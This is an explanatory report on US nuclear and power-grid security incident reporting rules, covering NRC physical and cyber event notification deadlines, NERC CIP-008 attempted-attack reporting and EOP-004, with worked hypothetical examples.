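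The NRC was more flexible about less urgent events. Its 2011 proposal would have given plants one hour to report a failed security system that they had not compensated for. NEI argued that such a failure was no immediate threat, and the NRC extended the deadline to eight hours. NEI also wanted eight hours instead of one to report a guard's weapon left uncontrolled inside the plant, and the NRC settled on four. B&W Nuclear Operations suggested moving every four-hour and eight-hour event into a 24-hour category. The NRC refused because it wanted to hear about the more significant events sooner.

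The new rule also gives plants four hours, instead of one, to report that someone brought contraband into a protected area or tried to. *New Physical Security Event Notification and Suspicious Activity Reporting Rule* (Reed, 2023) sets out the old and new texts side by side for licensees. Contraband here mainly means unauthorised weapons, explosives and other materials that someone could use for sabotage.

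There was also disagreement over when the clock should start. NEI argued that discovery happened only after staff had observed an event, informed the right people internally and decided that the event was reportable. Under that definition, the deadline would put little limit on how long a plant could take to decide. NEI also offered alternative wording from the NRC's guidance for fuel facilities, and the agency adopted a similar definition, under which the clock starts when a qualified person notices or learns of the event.

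Staff may still take time to assess an unclear event, but the NRC does not expect an exhaustive analysis. Under the guide, staff who remain unsure should call within the deadline. The plant faces no penalty if it later withdraws an invalid report.

### Reporting before anyone knows the intent

Under the 2011 proposal, whether plants had to report some events depended on "malevolent intent". A member of the public objected that a plant was unlikely to establish intent within an hour, and that only investigators, police or intelligence agencies had the ability and authority to judge it. NEI, by contrast, asked the NRC to add the phrase to more of the reporting triggers so that plants would not have to report innocent mistakes, such as an employee operating the wrong control.

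The NRC agreed with the member of the public and removed intent as a test for reporting. The same commenter had also pointed out that if a plant decided an attempt to bring in contraband was innocent, it would only have to record the attempt in its log, which inspectors might not read for a year. The agency would then have little chance to investigate a possible crime in time.

The final rule instead requires a plant to call the NRC within an hour when there is "reason to believe" that someone has committed, attempted or threatened one of the most serious acts, even if the evidence is incomplete. The guide's examples include an unsubstantiated bomb threat that the plant receives directly. The NRC also removed the word "credible" from the rule's description of threats because it thought government officials should judge credibility. The threshold for declaring an Unusual Event is higher because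 it requires a credible threat to the site, so a plant may have to report a threat to the NRC without declaring an emergency.

NEI's concern about innocent mistakes was reasonable, since a rule without an intent test will lead to more reports of them. The guide excludes a few harmless cases. For example, a plant need not report authorised maintenance as tampering if the trained worker who did it turns out to have had a lapsed qualification. Plants can retract reports of most other mistakes.

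### Retraction

A plant can retract a report if the event was invalid, turns out not to be reportable, or belonged in the log instead. NEI had asked for the last two grounds because the NRC's proposal covered only invalid events. To retract a report, the plant telephones the NRC, identifies the report and gives its reasons.

The plant can decide for itself that its first information was wrong, but the NRC does not expect it to determine whether anybody meant harm. For that, the plant can rely on a finding by the police, an intelligence agency or the NRC's own investigators. Intent still matters, but officials consider it after the report, when they have more time and evidence.

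The timing of a retraction affects what a plant must submit. In one of the guide's examples, a plant calls the NRC on day 0, retracts its report on day 35, and does not have to submit a written report. In another, a plant submits its written report on day 59 and retracts it on day 85. It must then submit a revised report that documents and explains the retraction, so that the NRC's file on the plant is complete.

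### Suspicious activity reports

Attackers may watch a site or test its defences long before they use force. Suspicious activity reports are meant to give police a chance to stop them at that stage. The examples in the Code of Federal Regulations include people watching the plant from a public road, drones that appear to be surveying the site, and outsiders who press staff for non-public details of security or emergency plans.

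The plant has to assess the activity and report it within four hours of discovery, unless it appears innocent after the assessment. Staff use the best information available, which may include their knowledge of the area and its residents. At a plant beside a popular fishing spot, for instance, they might reasonably ignore a man with binoculars whom they see every weekend. They can look at video or ask the local police before deciding, and asking the police does not commit them to treating the activity as suspicious.

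The regulation sets the order of the calls:

1. the local police
2. the local FBI field office
3. the NRC
4. the local air traffic control tower, if the activity involves aircraft near the site

Licensees report to the police first because the police are best placed to find the person while he or she is still nearby. The NRC uses the reports to assess threats across all its licensees, so it rejected a commenter's suggestion that a report to the FBI's local terrorism task force could make the report to the NRC unnecessary or less urgent. It did specify the FBI field office, at the FBI's request.

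Commenters also objected to the four-hour limit. One proposed 24 hours or the next business day, and NEI proposed eight hours. The NRC kept the limit at four hours so that police and the FBI could begin investigating promptly and share the information nationally.

Plants have considerable freedom to decide what is suspicious. The NRC does not intend to dispute their conclusions about particular events, and its inspectors check whether a plant has procedures, training and up-to-date contacts. This gives staff less reason to report everything for fear of a penalty. But the agency may not notice if a plant's threshold for reporting is too high, because activity that staff wrongly dismiss may leave no report to check.

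### What goes in the log

The log is for less serious problems, mostly failures in the security system that the plant compensated for in time, for example by posting a guard. The guide also lists missed patrols, poor lighting, and an employee who follows a colleague through a security door without using their own badge. The plant also logs cases where it wrongly gave someone access because they lied about their background, unless there are signs of tampering, sabotage or theft.

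Staff must make the entry within 24 hours of discovery and include whichever of 12 pieces of information apply. The table lists all 12, with an invented entry for a sensor on the fence around the protected area.

| Required information | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Time of discovery | 02:00 |
| Time of the event | 01:58 |
| Equipment or procedures affected | Intrusion sensor on the north fence |
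| Description | The sensor stopped sending a signal |
| Environmental conditions, if relevant | Heavy rain |
| Root cause | Water in a cable joint |
| Any human error | A technician missed a worn seal |
| Relevant earlier events, and whether past fixes worked | A repair to the same joint in April did not last |
| Whether the failure is a recurring one | Yes |
| Compensatory measures | A guard arrived at 02:07 |
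| Corrective actions | Replace the joint with a sealed type |
| Completion date | Within 14 days |

Several of these details help staff spot patterns. One failed sensor on a wet night is unremarkable, but five failures on the same stretch of fence may mean that the design is poor or that someone is testing the plant's response. The list has no item for a suspected deliberate cause, so staff would have to record that possibility under the root cause. If they suspect a deliberate act, they also need to consider whether the event requires a telephone report.

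The plant doesn't have to log an event that it has already reported by telephone or as suspicious activity. It also doesn't have to log blank ammunition used in training, or live ammunition found uncontrolled if there are five rounds or fewer. The NRC added these exceptions after licensees said that blanks often go missing during security exercises. The plant doesn't have to log a hunter who wanders onto the owner-controlled area either, although staff should consider whether the visit was suspicious.

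The guide lists the loss of control of a guard's weapon inside a protected area as an event for the log, but the regulation requires a call within four hours. Only the regulation is binding, so a plant should make the call.

Plants must keep their logs for three years after the last entry or until the licence ends, whichever is later, so a plant that operates for decades must keep its logs for decades. This makes it possible to spot slow trends, but the plant also has to protect a long record of its weaknesses.

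### One record or two

NEI wanted to abolish the separate log. Since 2009, power reactors have had to track security failures in their corrective action programmes, the general systems plants use to record problems and follow up repairs. NEI argued that the log duplicated this work and had become an administrative burden.

The NRC accepted part of the argument. It kept the recording requirement because some other kinds of site had no equivalent duty to track security failures in a corrective action programme, but it allowed licensees to use the log, the programme or both. Licensees that use the programme must include enough detail to follow trends and check that repairs work.

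Detailed entries in the corrective action programme can be a security risk, because many employees may be able to read them and an insider could use them to find out which part of the fence has no working sensor. But if the plant removes all the sensitive information, engineers may not be able to see that the same part keeps failing.

The regulation therefore lets a plant split the record. For the sensor in the table, the general system could show the model, the faulty joint, the repeated failure and the repair date. The restricted log, open only to people who need the sensitive details for their work, could show which stretch of fence had no detection, for how long, and where the guard stood. Engineers could then compare the joint with others of the same type without learning where the gap was.

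Splitting the record takes extra work, and the two parts can become inconsistent if staff update only one. Splitting may also hide little at a small site, where knowing a sensor's model could be enough to locate it. A plant would have to decide which details were safe to share for each type of equipment.

### A failed sensor, step by step

The same sensor can illustrate how an event moves between the log and the different reports. In this hypothetical case, the plant's security plan requires a guard at the fence within ten minutes of a sensor failure. Each actual plant's plan sets its own time limits.

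The operator in the alarm station sees the failure at 02:00, and a guard reaches the right place at 02:07. Because the plant has compensated in time, it does not call the NRC and only needs to log the failure by 02:00 the next day.

Now suppose the guard went to the wrong stretch of fence and a supervisor notices at 03:00. The NRC treats a failure as uncompensated if staff put the measure in place incorrectly, so a misplaced guard counts the same as a missing one. Someone could have entered the protected area undetected, and the plant must report the failure within eight hours. If the supervisor's observation counts as the discovery, the call is due by 11:00. Sending the guard to the right place does not cancel the report, because the time limit in the security plan has already passed.

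At 04:00, staff reviewing video see that a stranger tried to climb the fence at 02:30, gave up and walked away. The plant has four hours to report an attempted entry by an unauthorised person, so it must call by 08:00. It can report the sensor failure in the same call. Staff don't need to know who the person was or what he wanted. If the video had shown an armed group cutting through the fence, the plant would have started its armed response and had only 15 minutes to call.

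A technician then examines the sensor. If its cable has worn out, the deadlines don't change. If someone has cut the cable, the plant has evidence of tampering and must check whether a shorter deadline applies. The plant might have to call within four hours of finding the cut if the damage could have stopped guards from protecting a target set.

Three weeks later, the police identify the climber as a hunter who was looking for his dog, and conclude that he meant no harm. The plant can use this finding to retract its report of the attempted entry. If it does, it no longer has to send a written report about the attempt, since it has not yet sent one. The report about the sensor still stands, because the fence had a gap whether or not anyone meant to use it. The plant must send the NRC a written report on the sensor failure within 60 days of the call.

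In this example, the sensor failed the same way in both cases, and the guard's position determined whether the plant logged the failure or called the NRC. This gives plants a good reason to compensate quickly, and it spares the NRC a call about every broken sensor. But an intruder could test one sensor after another at a well-run plant. If staff took each failure for an ordinary fault, the NRC might see the pattern only when an inspector read the log.

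## The 2015 US rule on reporting cyberattacks at nuclear plants

Since 2015, US power reactors have reported cyberattacks under a separate NRC rule, 10 CFR 73.77. A technician can find a sensor cable that an intruder has cut, but an attacker who disables the sensor through its software may leave nothing visible. The attacker can also do this to several plants at once from another country.

### From advisories to law

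In March 2009 the NRC required power reactors to run cybersecurity programmes, but it did not require them to report attacks. Plants reported them voluntarily, following the agency's security advisories. These reports alerted the NRC, for example, to vendor software updates that contained malware, according to the NRC's *Cyber Security Event Notifications* (2015), the notice of the final rule. But the advisories set no deadlines, and a plant could report late or not at all.

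The NRC considered keeping the voluntary system but chose a binding rule because a cyberattack could hit many plants at once or spread quickly to other industries, and the agency wanted to hear about an attack early enough to warn them. Its 2006 and 2011 proposals had combined the reporting duties with rules on guards' weapons. When the weapons rules stalled, the NRC moved the reporting duties into a separate rule. The cyber rule took effect on 2 December 2015, and plants had until 2 May 2016 to comply.

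NEI wanted the reporting duty to wait until each plant's cybersecurity plan was fully in effect. The NRC refused because that could take several years. At a public meeting in 2014, a commenter warned that preparing for the reporting rule might take specialists away from building the plants' cybersecurity programmes. The NRC acknowledged the problem but kept its timetable, partly because the new duties resembled what plants were already doing voluntarily.

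The separation also narrowed the rule's scope. The 2015 rule covered only power reactors, while the NRC's 2006 proposal would have applied cyber reporting to other sites too, such as fuel cycle facilities.

### The tiers

The table lists the triggers for reporting under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Cyber security event notifications*. "Protected functions" are a plant's safety, security and emergency preparedness functions, including communications with people off site. "Protected systems" are the digital systems and networks that the plant's cybersecurity programme must cover.

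| Deadline | Trigger | Written report within 60 days of the call? |
|---|---|---|
| Call within 1 hour of discovery | A cyberattack that adversely affected protected functions, either directly or by compromising support systems | Yes |
| Call within 4 hours of discovery | A cyberattack that could have had such an effect | Yes |
| Call within 4 hours of discovery | A suspected or actual cyberattack by someone with physical or electronic access to protected systems | Yes |
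| Call within 4 hours of telling another agency | The plant has notified a local, state or other federal agency of an event related to its cybersecurity programme that needs no other call under the rule | No |
| Call within 8 hours of receiving the information | Behaviour, activities or statements that may be a sign of intelligence gathering or planning for a cyberattack on protected systems | No |
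| Record within 24 hours of discovery | Vulnerabilities, weaknesses, failures and deficiencies in the cybersecurity programme | No |

The shortest deadline for reporting a cyberattack is one hour, whereas plants must report an armed attack within 15 minutes. Plants have eight hours to report signs that someone is planning a cyberattack, but only four to report suspicious activity outside the fence. Commenters asked for eight hours in both cases, and the NRC agreed only for the cyberattack reports.

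The insider tier applies even if the attack has no effect on the plant. According to the NRC's guide for licensees, *Cybersecurity Event Notifications* (2023), it covers employees, contractors and vendors. It can also cover IT staff at the company's headquarters who aren't allowed into the plant unescorted but can access its systems electronically.

Plants use their corrective action programmes to record weaknesses. NEI had asked for this instead of a separate security log, and the NRC agreed in full for cyber events.

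The March 2026 amendments for Part 53 plants also extended this rule to those plants without changing its deadlines. In June the NRC proposed revising the rule as part of its wider security changes. It also proposed removing references to the rule from the form plants use for written reports, which suggests plants would stop using that form for cyberattacks. The NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026), dated February, scheduled the final version for 23 November.

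### Classifying by function

The NRC planned to classify cyber events much as it classifies failed fence sensors, by whether the plant had compensated for the problem. NEI pointed out that plants' cybersecurity plans did not define "compensatory" or "uncompensated". The NRC dropped the idea and based the main tiers on whether an attack had harmed the functions of protected equipment, or could have. This matched the existing federal regulation on cybersecurity programmes, which required plants to prevent such harm.

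The rule's text does not mention malware, phishing or any other technique. Under the NRC's guide, a plant must call the agency within an hour if an attack disrupts its intrusion alarms, whatever method the attacker used. If an attack cuts off the remote control of a vehicle barrier that is already blocking the road, the plant has four hours to call, because no one could have driven through. The four-hour deadline can also apply if an analogue backup keeps a function going after an attack on its digital controls. An attack that impairs the ability to shut down the reactor must be reported within an hour, even if nobody needed to shut it down at the time.

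Operators can apply this test without understanding the malware if they know what the affected equipment does. This helps because, as NRC staff acknowledge in the guide, the first person to call may know little about cybersecurity. The test should also stay useful longer than a list of attack techniques.

It is less clear whether the one-hour deadline applies when an attack triggers a safety system that then works as designed. The guide's definition of "adverse impact" excludes some such cases, but its one-hour examples include an attack that interrupts the plant's normal operation. If an attack on a support system led to a safe automatic shutdown, the guide could support either conclusion. Calling within the hour would be safer.

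Theft is also hard to classify under the rule, because copying a file need not stop anything from working. One commenter wanted the cyber events to include an example of attempts to steal business secrets, but the NRC considered such attempts outside the scope of the cybersecurity rules. The guide does list one kind of data theft as an eight-hour event, in which an unknown party secretly runs malware on a less protected network and extracts data. The NRC treats this as intelligence gathering. An AI developer's model weights may be the main target, so a scheme like this could give the most serious loss one of the longest reporting deadlines.

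### Malware on a maintenance laptop

The guide calls the equipment that plants must protect "critical digital assets". These are computers, communication systems and networks that are part of a critical system, or that support one so closely that an attack on them could harm a protected function. Plants may isolate the networks that contain these assets, or put those networks behind a device that lets data flow in only one direction.

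In a hypothetical case, a technician plans to use a laptop to test the digital controller of a cooling pump. At 09:00 on Monday, before the technician connects the laptop, a scan finds malware on it. The malware has not reached the controller or any other critical digital asset, so the plant does not have to report it as an attack that could have harmed a protected function. If the infection exposed a weakness in the cybersecurity programme, such as a missed scan the week before, the plant must record that weakness by 09:00 on Tuesday. NRC staff also encourage plants to report such cases voluntarily, because the same malware may threaten other plants.

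The plant could still have to call if the facts were different. If the laptop had gone missing over the weekend and come back infected, the plant would have four hours to call, because the guide's four-hour events include the loss of a maintenance device that later shows signs of tampering. It would also have four hours if staff suspected that an employee with access to protected systems had planted the malware as part of an attack. It would have eight hours if staff had credible information that an outsider had aimed the malware at those systems.

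The plant also needs to decide in advance whether the laptop is a critical digital asset. The guide's definition includes equipment that provides a pathway to critical systems, which could cover a laptop that technicians regularly plug into controllers. If the plant classes the laptop as a critical digital asset, finding malware on it could be enough to require a call within four hours.

Suppose Monday's scan missed the malware, which spread to the controller when the technician connected the laptop. Antivirus software on the controller raises an alert at 09:00 on Tuesday. The pump still works, but the malware could have stopped it, so the plant must call the NRC by 13:00 and send a written report within 60 days. If the malware prevents the controller from starting the pump, and this impairs the plant's ability to cool the reactor, the plant must call by 10:00. The NRC may then ask the plant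 to keep a telephone line open.

### When an intrusion has gone unnoticed for months

If the malware reached the controller in March but stayed hidden until an antivirus update detected it in September, the deadline would run from September. When the plant calls the NRC, it should give the time of discovery and, if known, the time the event occurred, so the NRC can see how long the intruder had access. The cyber rule has no cut-off for old intrusions, whereas the NRC's notification rule for reactor safety covers certain non-emergency events only if they occurred within the three years before discovery.

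It can be hard to say when staff discovered an intrusion, because they may work out what happened over days. NEI and B&W Nuclear Operations argued that the time limit for reporting should start only once staff had decided that an event was reportable, an argument NEI also made about physical security. The NRC replied that this decision could take hours or even days, and that the time to report an event was "upon recognition".

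This answer works well when staff have recognised an attack but not finished investigating it. The guide does not cover cases where someone saw the evidence and misread it, and there the answer works less well. If an analyst had dismissed an alert about the controller in April as a false alarm, an inspector might argue that discovery happened then, while the plant could reply that nobody recognised an attack until September. The NRC's answer supports the plant's position, but it could also let a plant report later because its analysis was poor.

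Later findings can also change the deadline. Suppose the plant reports the malware in September as an attack that could have caused harm, and two days later investigators learn that it had disabled the pump for a day in June. Under the rule's wording, the plant has now discovered an attack that harmed a protected function, so it would have to call the NRC within an hour. In any case, plants must telephone the NRC with significant new information.

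Because the deadlines start only at discovery, they give a plant no reason to look for hidden intruders. That reason has to come from its cybersecurity programme. For example, plants carry out regular vulnerability assessments, and under the guide they must record any they miss.

### Telling an attack from a malfunction

The draft guidance listed a critical digital asset that had "failed" as an example of a reportable event. NEI objected that equipment fails for many reasons unrelated to an attack, and the NRC agreed. The revised example requires signs of unauthorised activity and excludes ordinary mechanical and electrical faults.

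As with physical security, NEI asked for an intent test to exclude human error, and the NRC refused, this time because it said reporting depended on an event's potential consequences. But the main reporting requirements still apply only to a "cyberattack", which the guide defines as an event where there is reason to believe that an adversary has harmed, or tried to harm, a protected function. Staff don't have to establish the adversary's motive. Once they suspect an attack, the deadline for reporting it depends on the function affected. If a faulty software update disables the intrusion alarms, the plant loses the same function as it would in an attack, but this rule may require only a record.

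An antivirus or intrusion detection alert is usually an obvious sign of an attack. When the signs are less clear, the guide allows a preliminary assessment to rule out common faults. It sets no time limit for this, although NRC staff would rather a plant report early and later retract the report than report late. Plant staff can discuss a doubtful case with the NRC's security specialists if time permits. If the case is still unclear, plant staff should call the NRC within the deadline that fits best. Talking to the NRC inspector at the plant does not count as a notification.

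The NRC also had to limit the number of reports. NEI warned that malware attempts on less protected networks were so common that reporting every one would burden both plants and the agency. The NRC narrowed the example to attacks found on critical systems, critical digital assets or protected networks. This spares plants many calls about routine malware, but the NRC may not hear of an attacker who is still working through the business network. The 2023 guide partly addresses this by including coordinated or targeted activity against devices that support critical digital assets, such as the kiosks that scan portable media, among the events plants must report within eight hours.

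An attacker who makes sabotage look like wear could still get past the preliminary assessment. If malware stopped the pump controller once a month, staff might blame a bad component and replace the controller. NRC staff recommend that plants periodically review their corrective action records for trends in cybersecurity failures. If the new controller failed in the same way, such a review could give staff a reason to check its software, but only if someone had recorded the earlier failures as a possible cybersecurity problem.

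## Attempted attacks on the North American power grid

US nuclear plants must report a cyberattack that could have harmed a protected function, even if it did not. Until 2021, the main cybersecurity standard for the power grid had no such requirement. Grid operators had to report an attack only if it had compromised or disrupted the tasks that keep the grid running, and they reported none in 2015 or 2016.

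The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes these rules as reliability standards, which become binding in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. FERC can order NERC to change a standard but leaves the drafting to NERC. Utility staff fill most of the seats on the drafting teams, and the industry votes on the drafts, so the companies that must report incidents have a large say in what counts as one.

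### Two years without a reportable incident

The standard for cyber incidents is CIP-008. Its fifth version defined a "Cyber Security Incident" as a malicious act or suspicious event that compromised or disrupted certain protected systems, or was an attempt to do so. But operators only had to report a "Reportable Cyber Security Incident", one that had "compromised or disrupted one or more reliability tasks". So they did not have to report an intruder who got through a firewall and explored the control network without interfering with any of those tasks.

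FERC's *Cyber Security Incident Reporting Reliability Standards* (2018) compared the resulting figures with those from other government channels. NERC recorded no reportable incidents for 2016. Electricity companies reported two actual and two suspected cyberattacks that year on the disturbance form they also file with the Department of Energy. ICS-CERT, a federal team that helped operators of industrial control systems, responded to 59 incidents in the energy sector.

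The figure of 59 includes oil and gas, and ICS-CERT did not publish a separate number for electricity, so the four reports to the Energy Department are a closer comparison. They suggest that companies were telling one part of the government about events that fell below the threshold in CIP-008. NERC itself had warned that a year without reportable incidents did not necessarily mean the risk was low, and had recommended counting "zero-consequence incidents" that might be precursors to something worse.

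### What FERC ordered

On 19 July 2018, FERC issued Order No. 848, which directed NERC to extend mandatory reporting to cover attempted attacks, and attacks on the defences around the systems that run the grid. Operators would have to report a compromise, or an attempted compromise, of the electronic security perimeter, which is the logical border around a protected network. They would also have to report the same for systems that control or monitor access to that network, such as firewalls, authentication servers and intrusion detection. FERC reasoned that an attacker who controlled one of these systems could more easily get inside and take over the equipment. The NRC had used similar reasoning when it moved its triggers for armed attacks one zone further from the reactor.

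Each report would have to state what effect on operations the attacker achieved or attempted, the method of attack, and how far the attacker got or tried to get. The Department of Homeland Security already used these three attributes in its reporting across industries, so officials could compare the results.

NERC supported broader reporting but wanted to collect the information through a standing data request, which it could change more easily than a standard. FERC preferred a standard because it could review and approve the text and had established powers to audit and enforce compliance. FERC left NERC free to use data requests for any additional information.

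### Objections about volume and vagueness

Many companies feared they would have to report huge numbers of trivial events. EnergySec, an industry security group, told FERC that failed logins were mostly harmless and far too numerous for mandatory reporting. It also called identifying an attempted compromise "highly subjective". The power company NRG wanted "attempt" to mean something more serious than a port scan, an automated check for open network connections. Idaho Power said extra reporting would use up its limited resources for monitoring and defending its systems.

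FERC replied that operators already had to record successful and failed logins under another standard, so reporting would add little work. This answers only part of the objection, because a computer can record a failed login automatically but a person has to judge whether it was an attack or an engineer who had forgotten a password.

Trade associations also warned that a mandatory rule would harm voluntary information sharing, because companies would shift their attention to compliance. FERC found no compelling explanation of why that would happen. The utility APS suggested the simpler remedy of sending copies of the Energy Department form to the other agencies. That would have passed on the four reports from 2016 but would not have widened the set of events companies had to report.

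One group, Resilient Societies, thought the proposal was too narrow and could miss malware that had not yet done anything. FERC disagreed, saying that malware in a protected network or its access controls would count as an attempted compromise. But it left NERC to decide during drafting how serious an attempt had to be.

### The revised standard

NERC published a first draft in October 2018 and received 86 sets of comments from about 116 companies in less than three weeks, according to its *2018-02 Modifications to CIP-008 Cyber Security Incident Reporting* (2018). NERC's *CIP-008-6 Consideration of Comments Summary Report* (2018) shows that several commenters asked for a clearer definition of attempts to compromise. FERC approved the final standard, CIP-008-6, in June 2019, and it took effect on 1 January 2021.

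The table compares the old and new reporting duties for systems that NERC rates as having a high or medium impact on the grid. Each deadline starts when the operator decides that an event falls into the category.

| Event | CIP-008-5 | CIP-008-6 |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker disrupts a system that performs a reliability task | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| An attacker takes over a firewall guarding that system but disrupts nothing | No report | 1 hour |
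| An attacker fails to get in, and the event meets the operator's criteria for an attempt | No report | End of the next calendar day |
| An attacker fails to get in, and the event does not meet those criteria | No report | No report |

The last two rows depend on criteria that each operator writes for itself. ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that check compliance, reminded operators in *Finding and fixing trouble spots in your Incident Response Program* (2022) that their response plans must define "attempts to compromise". The definition should give staff clear criteria for judging an event.

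It makes sense to let operators set their own criteria, because twenty failed logins in a night might be alarming at a small utility with five remote users but normal at a large one with thousands. However, two operators can then see the same activity and only one of them has to report it. An operator can also comply with the standard while using criteria that almost nothing meets.

Operators also have leeway over when they report, because the deadline runs from when they themselves decide that an event was an attack. The NRC refused to give nuclear plants this leeway. If analysts take three weeks to decide whether a series of logins was an attack, the report is due the day after they decide.

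Operators send their reports to the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), which NERC runs, and to the federal cybersecurity agency CISA, which took over ICS-CERT's role. FERC gets an anonymised public summary once a year but does not receive the individual reports under the standard.

### Seventeen reports in five years

Operators submitted very few reports under the new category: two for 2021, eight for 2022, and three each for 2023 and 2024, according to NERC's *2024 Annual Report on Cyber Security Incidents* (2025). None of these 16 met the definition of a Reportable Cyber Security Incident. NERC received one report for 2025, the fewest in any year on record, according to RTO Insider's *NERC* (2026).

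The three reports for 2024 give an idea of what operators chose to report:

- One operator received 20 alerts about failed logins to a gateway that leads to a protected system. The attempts came from internet addresses in Wyoming and Florida but used the same username, so staff suspected a single attacker.
- Another had two waves of failed logins to its remote access system, about a month apart. The second locked around 20 users out of their accounts and put a strain on the IT help desk.
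- A third saw a foreign address scanning the network it uses to monitor and control equipment. The firewall blocked the scan after the first connections.

None of the attackers got into a protected system. The annual figures count reports rather than attempts, and the second operator, for example, described both waves in one report. NERC thought the first wave might have been a precursor to the second. If so, promptly reporting the first wave could have given other operators about a month to prepare.

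The other years' reports cover more varied attacks. Malware was the most common method over the four years, at about 38 percent of reports. *A collective effort to share malicious cyber activity benefits all*, from MRO, another regional body, describes a 2023 case in which ransomware hit an outside company that supported a maintenance management system. The system stopped working, but the grid was unaffected. An event like this would probably have gone unreported under the old threshold.

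NERC has become more open about attempted attacks. In its *Annual Report on Cyber Security Incidents* (2022), it gave the number of reports for 2021 but asked FERC to keep the descriptions confidential for five years, because they included attack methods and defences that could help someone plan an attack. The report for 2024 left out the companies' names but described each attack in enough detail for other operators to look for the same signs.

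### Why the numbers stayed low

The low numbers could mean that few attackers reach the grid's best-protected systems, or that operators see attempted attacks but do not classify them that way. The first year's figure surprised NERC enough that it began a review.

NERC's *CIP-008-6 Effectiveness Study Summary* (2022) found no material change in the number of reports since the new standard took effect. The study used questionnaires sent to about 30 operators and earlier compliance checks. Most operators had advanced detection tools and trained staff, so poor detection was not the obvious explanation. But the standard allowed subjective criteria for what counted as an attempt, and most operators also left their staff some discretion in applying them.

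The study did not estimate how many attempts went unreported, so it does not prove that the criteria kept the number of reports low. But the 2024 cases make that explanation more plausible. Password guessing and network scans are common, and it seems unlikely that only three operators in the country experienced anything similar in a year. Order No. 848 had removed the requirement for actual disruption, but operators could still set a high threshold of their own.

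Control Global's *NERC cyber security incident reporting is obscuring the truth* counts seven cyber-related outages in the United States that each affected at least 80,000 customers. It also cites a control centre that lost all its monitoring or control capability, along with its main and backup means of communication. CIP-008 covers malicious acts and suspicious events, but a faulty software update can also cause a control centre to lose its monitoring. The example is therefore better evidence that a count of attacks misses serious computer failures than that operators are hiding attacks.

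### Trying to define an attempt

The 2022 study recommended a minimum threshold that every operator would have to use, but not one so low that operators would have to report every port scan, phishing email or antivirus alert. NERC's *Project 2022-05 Modifications to CIP-008 Reporting Threshold* was meant to produce such a threshold, but the industry was again divided. In comments that NERC published in 2022, a committee of regional grid operators argued that NERC should rely on detection methods already in two other standards instead of adding language to CIP-008. NERC's Standards Committee first declined to advance the project and asked for a fuller response to critics, as RTO Insider's *NERC Standards Committee Sends Back Cybersecurity Proposals* reported. The Standards Committee accepted a revised request in July 2023.

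In April 2025, the drafting team considered an approach much like the regional operators' suggestion. According to NERC's *Meeting Notes Project 2022-05 Modifications to CIP-008 Reporting Threshold Drafting Team* (2025), each operator's criteria would have had to include at least the events and alarms that six other standards already required it to detect. Members liked the idea because it needed few changes, but noted that it might require staff to review everyday events such as successful logins. Two weeks later they decided that it would not solve the problem and went back to an earlier draft. Under that draft, operators would first sort through "Events of Interest" and then decide which were a "Cyber Security Incident" or an "Attempted Cyber Security Incident".

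The team also struggled with intent, because an attempt seems to require someone who is trying to do something, and a log shows only what happened. At the May meeting, NERC recorded that operators were not classifying some events as compromises because those events had no direct effect on the grid. Operators were apparently still applying the old threshold after the standard had dropped it.

Later that month, a team member from the Bonneville Power Administration proposed wording that avoided both problems. According to NERC's notes, it covered any action that "circumvents, disables, or renders ineffective" a required security control, regardless of the practical effect on the grid. Staff could apply this test without knowing the motive, and it would cover an intruder who switched off an alarm and then left. But in two of the 2024 cases, the failed logins from Wyoming and Florida and the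 blocked scan, the controls worked, so neither would clearly count as an attempt under this wording alone. A definition based on defeated controls therefore also needs to cover serious attempts that the controls stop, which brings back the difficulty of deciding what is serious.

NERC's notes show that in July 2025 the team approved a draft for informal comment, along with changes to the separate standard for low-impact systems. The comment period ended on 24 October (Coyne, 2025, *Standards Subject to Future Enforcement*). The first formal ballot was open until 23 September 2026 (Coyne, 2026, *Standards Update*), more than four years after the study recommended a minimum threshold.

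Another version of the standard, CIP-008-7.1, will take effect on 1 July 2028, before any new threshold does. It is one of 11 revised standards that deal with virtualisation, which means running several virtual computers on one physical machine (ReliabilityFirst, *CMEP Monthly Update Letter August 2026*, 2026).

### Gunfire, vandalism and theft

A break-in can count as a cyber incident under CIP-008 if the intruder enters the secure area around a control system. Operators report most other physical attacks through the Energy Department's form DOE-417 (also called OE-417) and under another NERC standard, EOP-004.

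The form gives operators one hour to report a physical attack that causes major interruptions or has a major impact on critical facilities. They have six hours to report an attack that could affect the reliability of the grid, or vandalism that targets security equipment. Damage to even an inexpensive camera can be urgent, because someone may have broken it to prepare for an attack.

EOP-004 covers damage to a facility from actual or suspected intentional human action, physical threats that could degrade a facility's normal operation, and suspicious devices or activity. Operators have 24 hours or until the end of the next business day to report, whichever is later. Unlike the older versions of CIP-008, EOP-004 can require a report when nothing has broken.

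An earlier NERC standard had required operators to report "sabotage". FERC asked for a clearer definition, but the team that drafted EOP-004-2, in force from 2014, removed the word instead. The team thought sabotage was almost impossible to tell from vandalism until the police had investigated. The phrase "suspected intentional human action" is easier for operators to apply, because someone who finds bullet holes in a transformer can report them without knowing whether a bored teenager or an extremist fired the gun.

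On Christmas Day 2022, attacks on four substations near Tacoma, Washington, cut power to thousands of customers. Because several sites were hit on the same day, it looked like a coordinated attack on the grid. Federal prosecutors later charged two men, one of whom told investigators that they had cut the power so that they could burgle a local business. Until then, other utilities had good reason to prepare for more attacks. Domestic extremists had also shown an intent to attack electricity infrastructure, according to a NERC finding quoted in Industrial Cyber's *NERC 2023 State of Reliability finds cyber and physical security continues to*.

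Under EOP-004, operators do not have to report theft unless it degrades the normal operation of a facility, which keeps many copper thefts out of the reporting system. This exception works because a utility can replace the copper, but it would not suit stolen model weights.

*Main Articles* (2026), from Texas RE, the body that oversees compliance in Texas, lists theft, gunfire damage, vandalism and tampering as major risks to the grid. The 2026 compliance plan therefore focused on two requirements of CIP-014, the standard for protecting the most important substations. Under those requirements, operators must assess the threats to these sites and have security plans for them.

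NERC's *Board of Trustees Annual Meeting* (2026) lists new versions of both physical standards on the agenda for 17 June, and NERC asked FERC to approve the revised CIP-014 in July. The changes to EOP-004 were prompted by accidents rather than attacks. Its thresholds for lost generation suited large conventional power stations. *NERC Std Balloting Summary* (2026), from New York's reliability council, NYSRC, reports that several disturbances had each knocked out solar power at many sites without reaching those thresholds. The council says operators should report such events because they point to risks across the whole system. As with the cyber standard, a threshold based on the size of the loss had hidden a pattern of smaller events.

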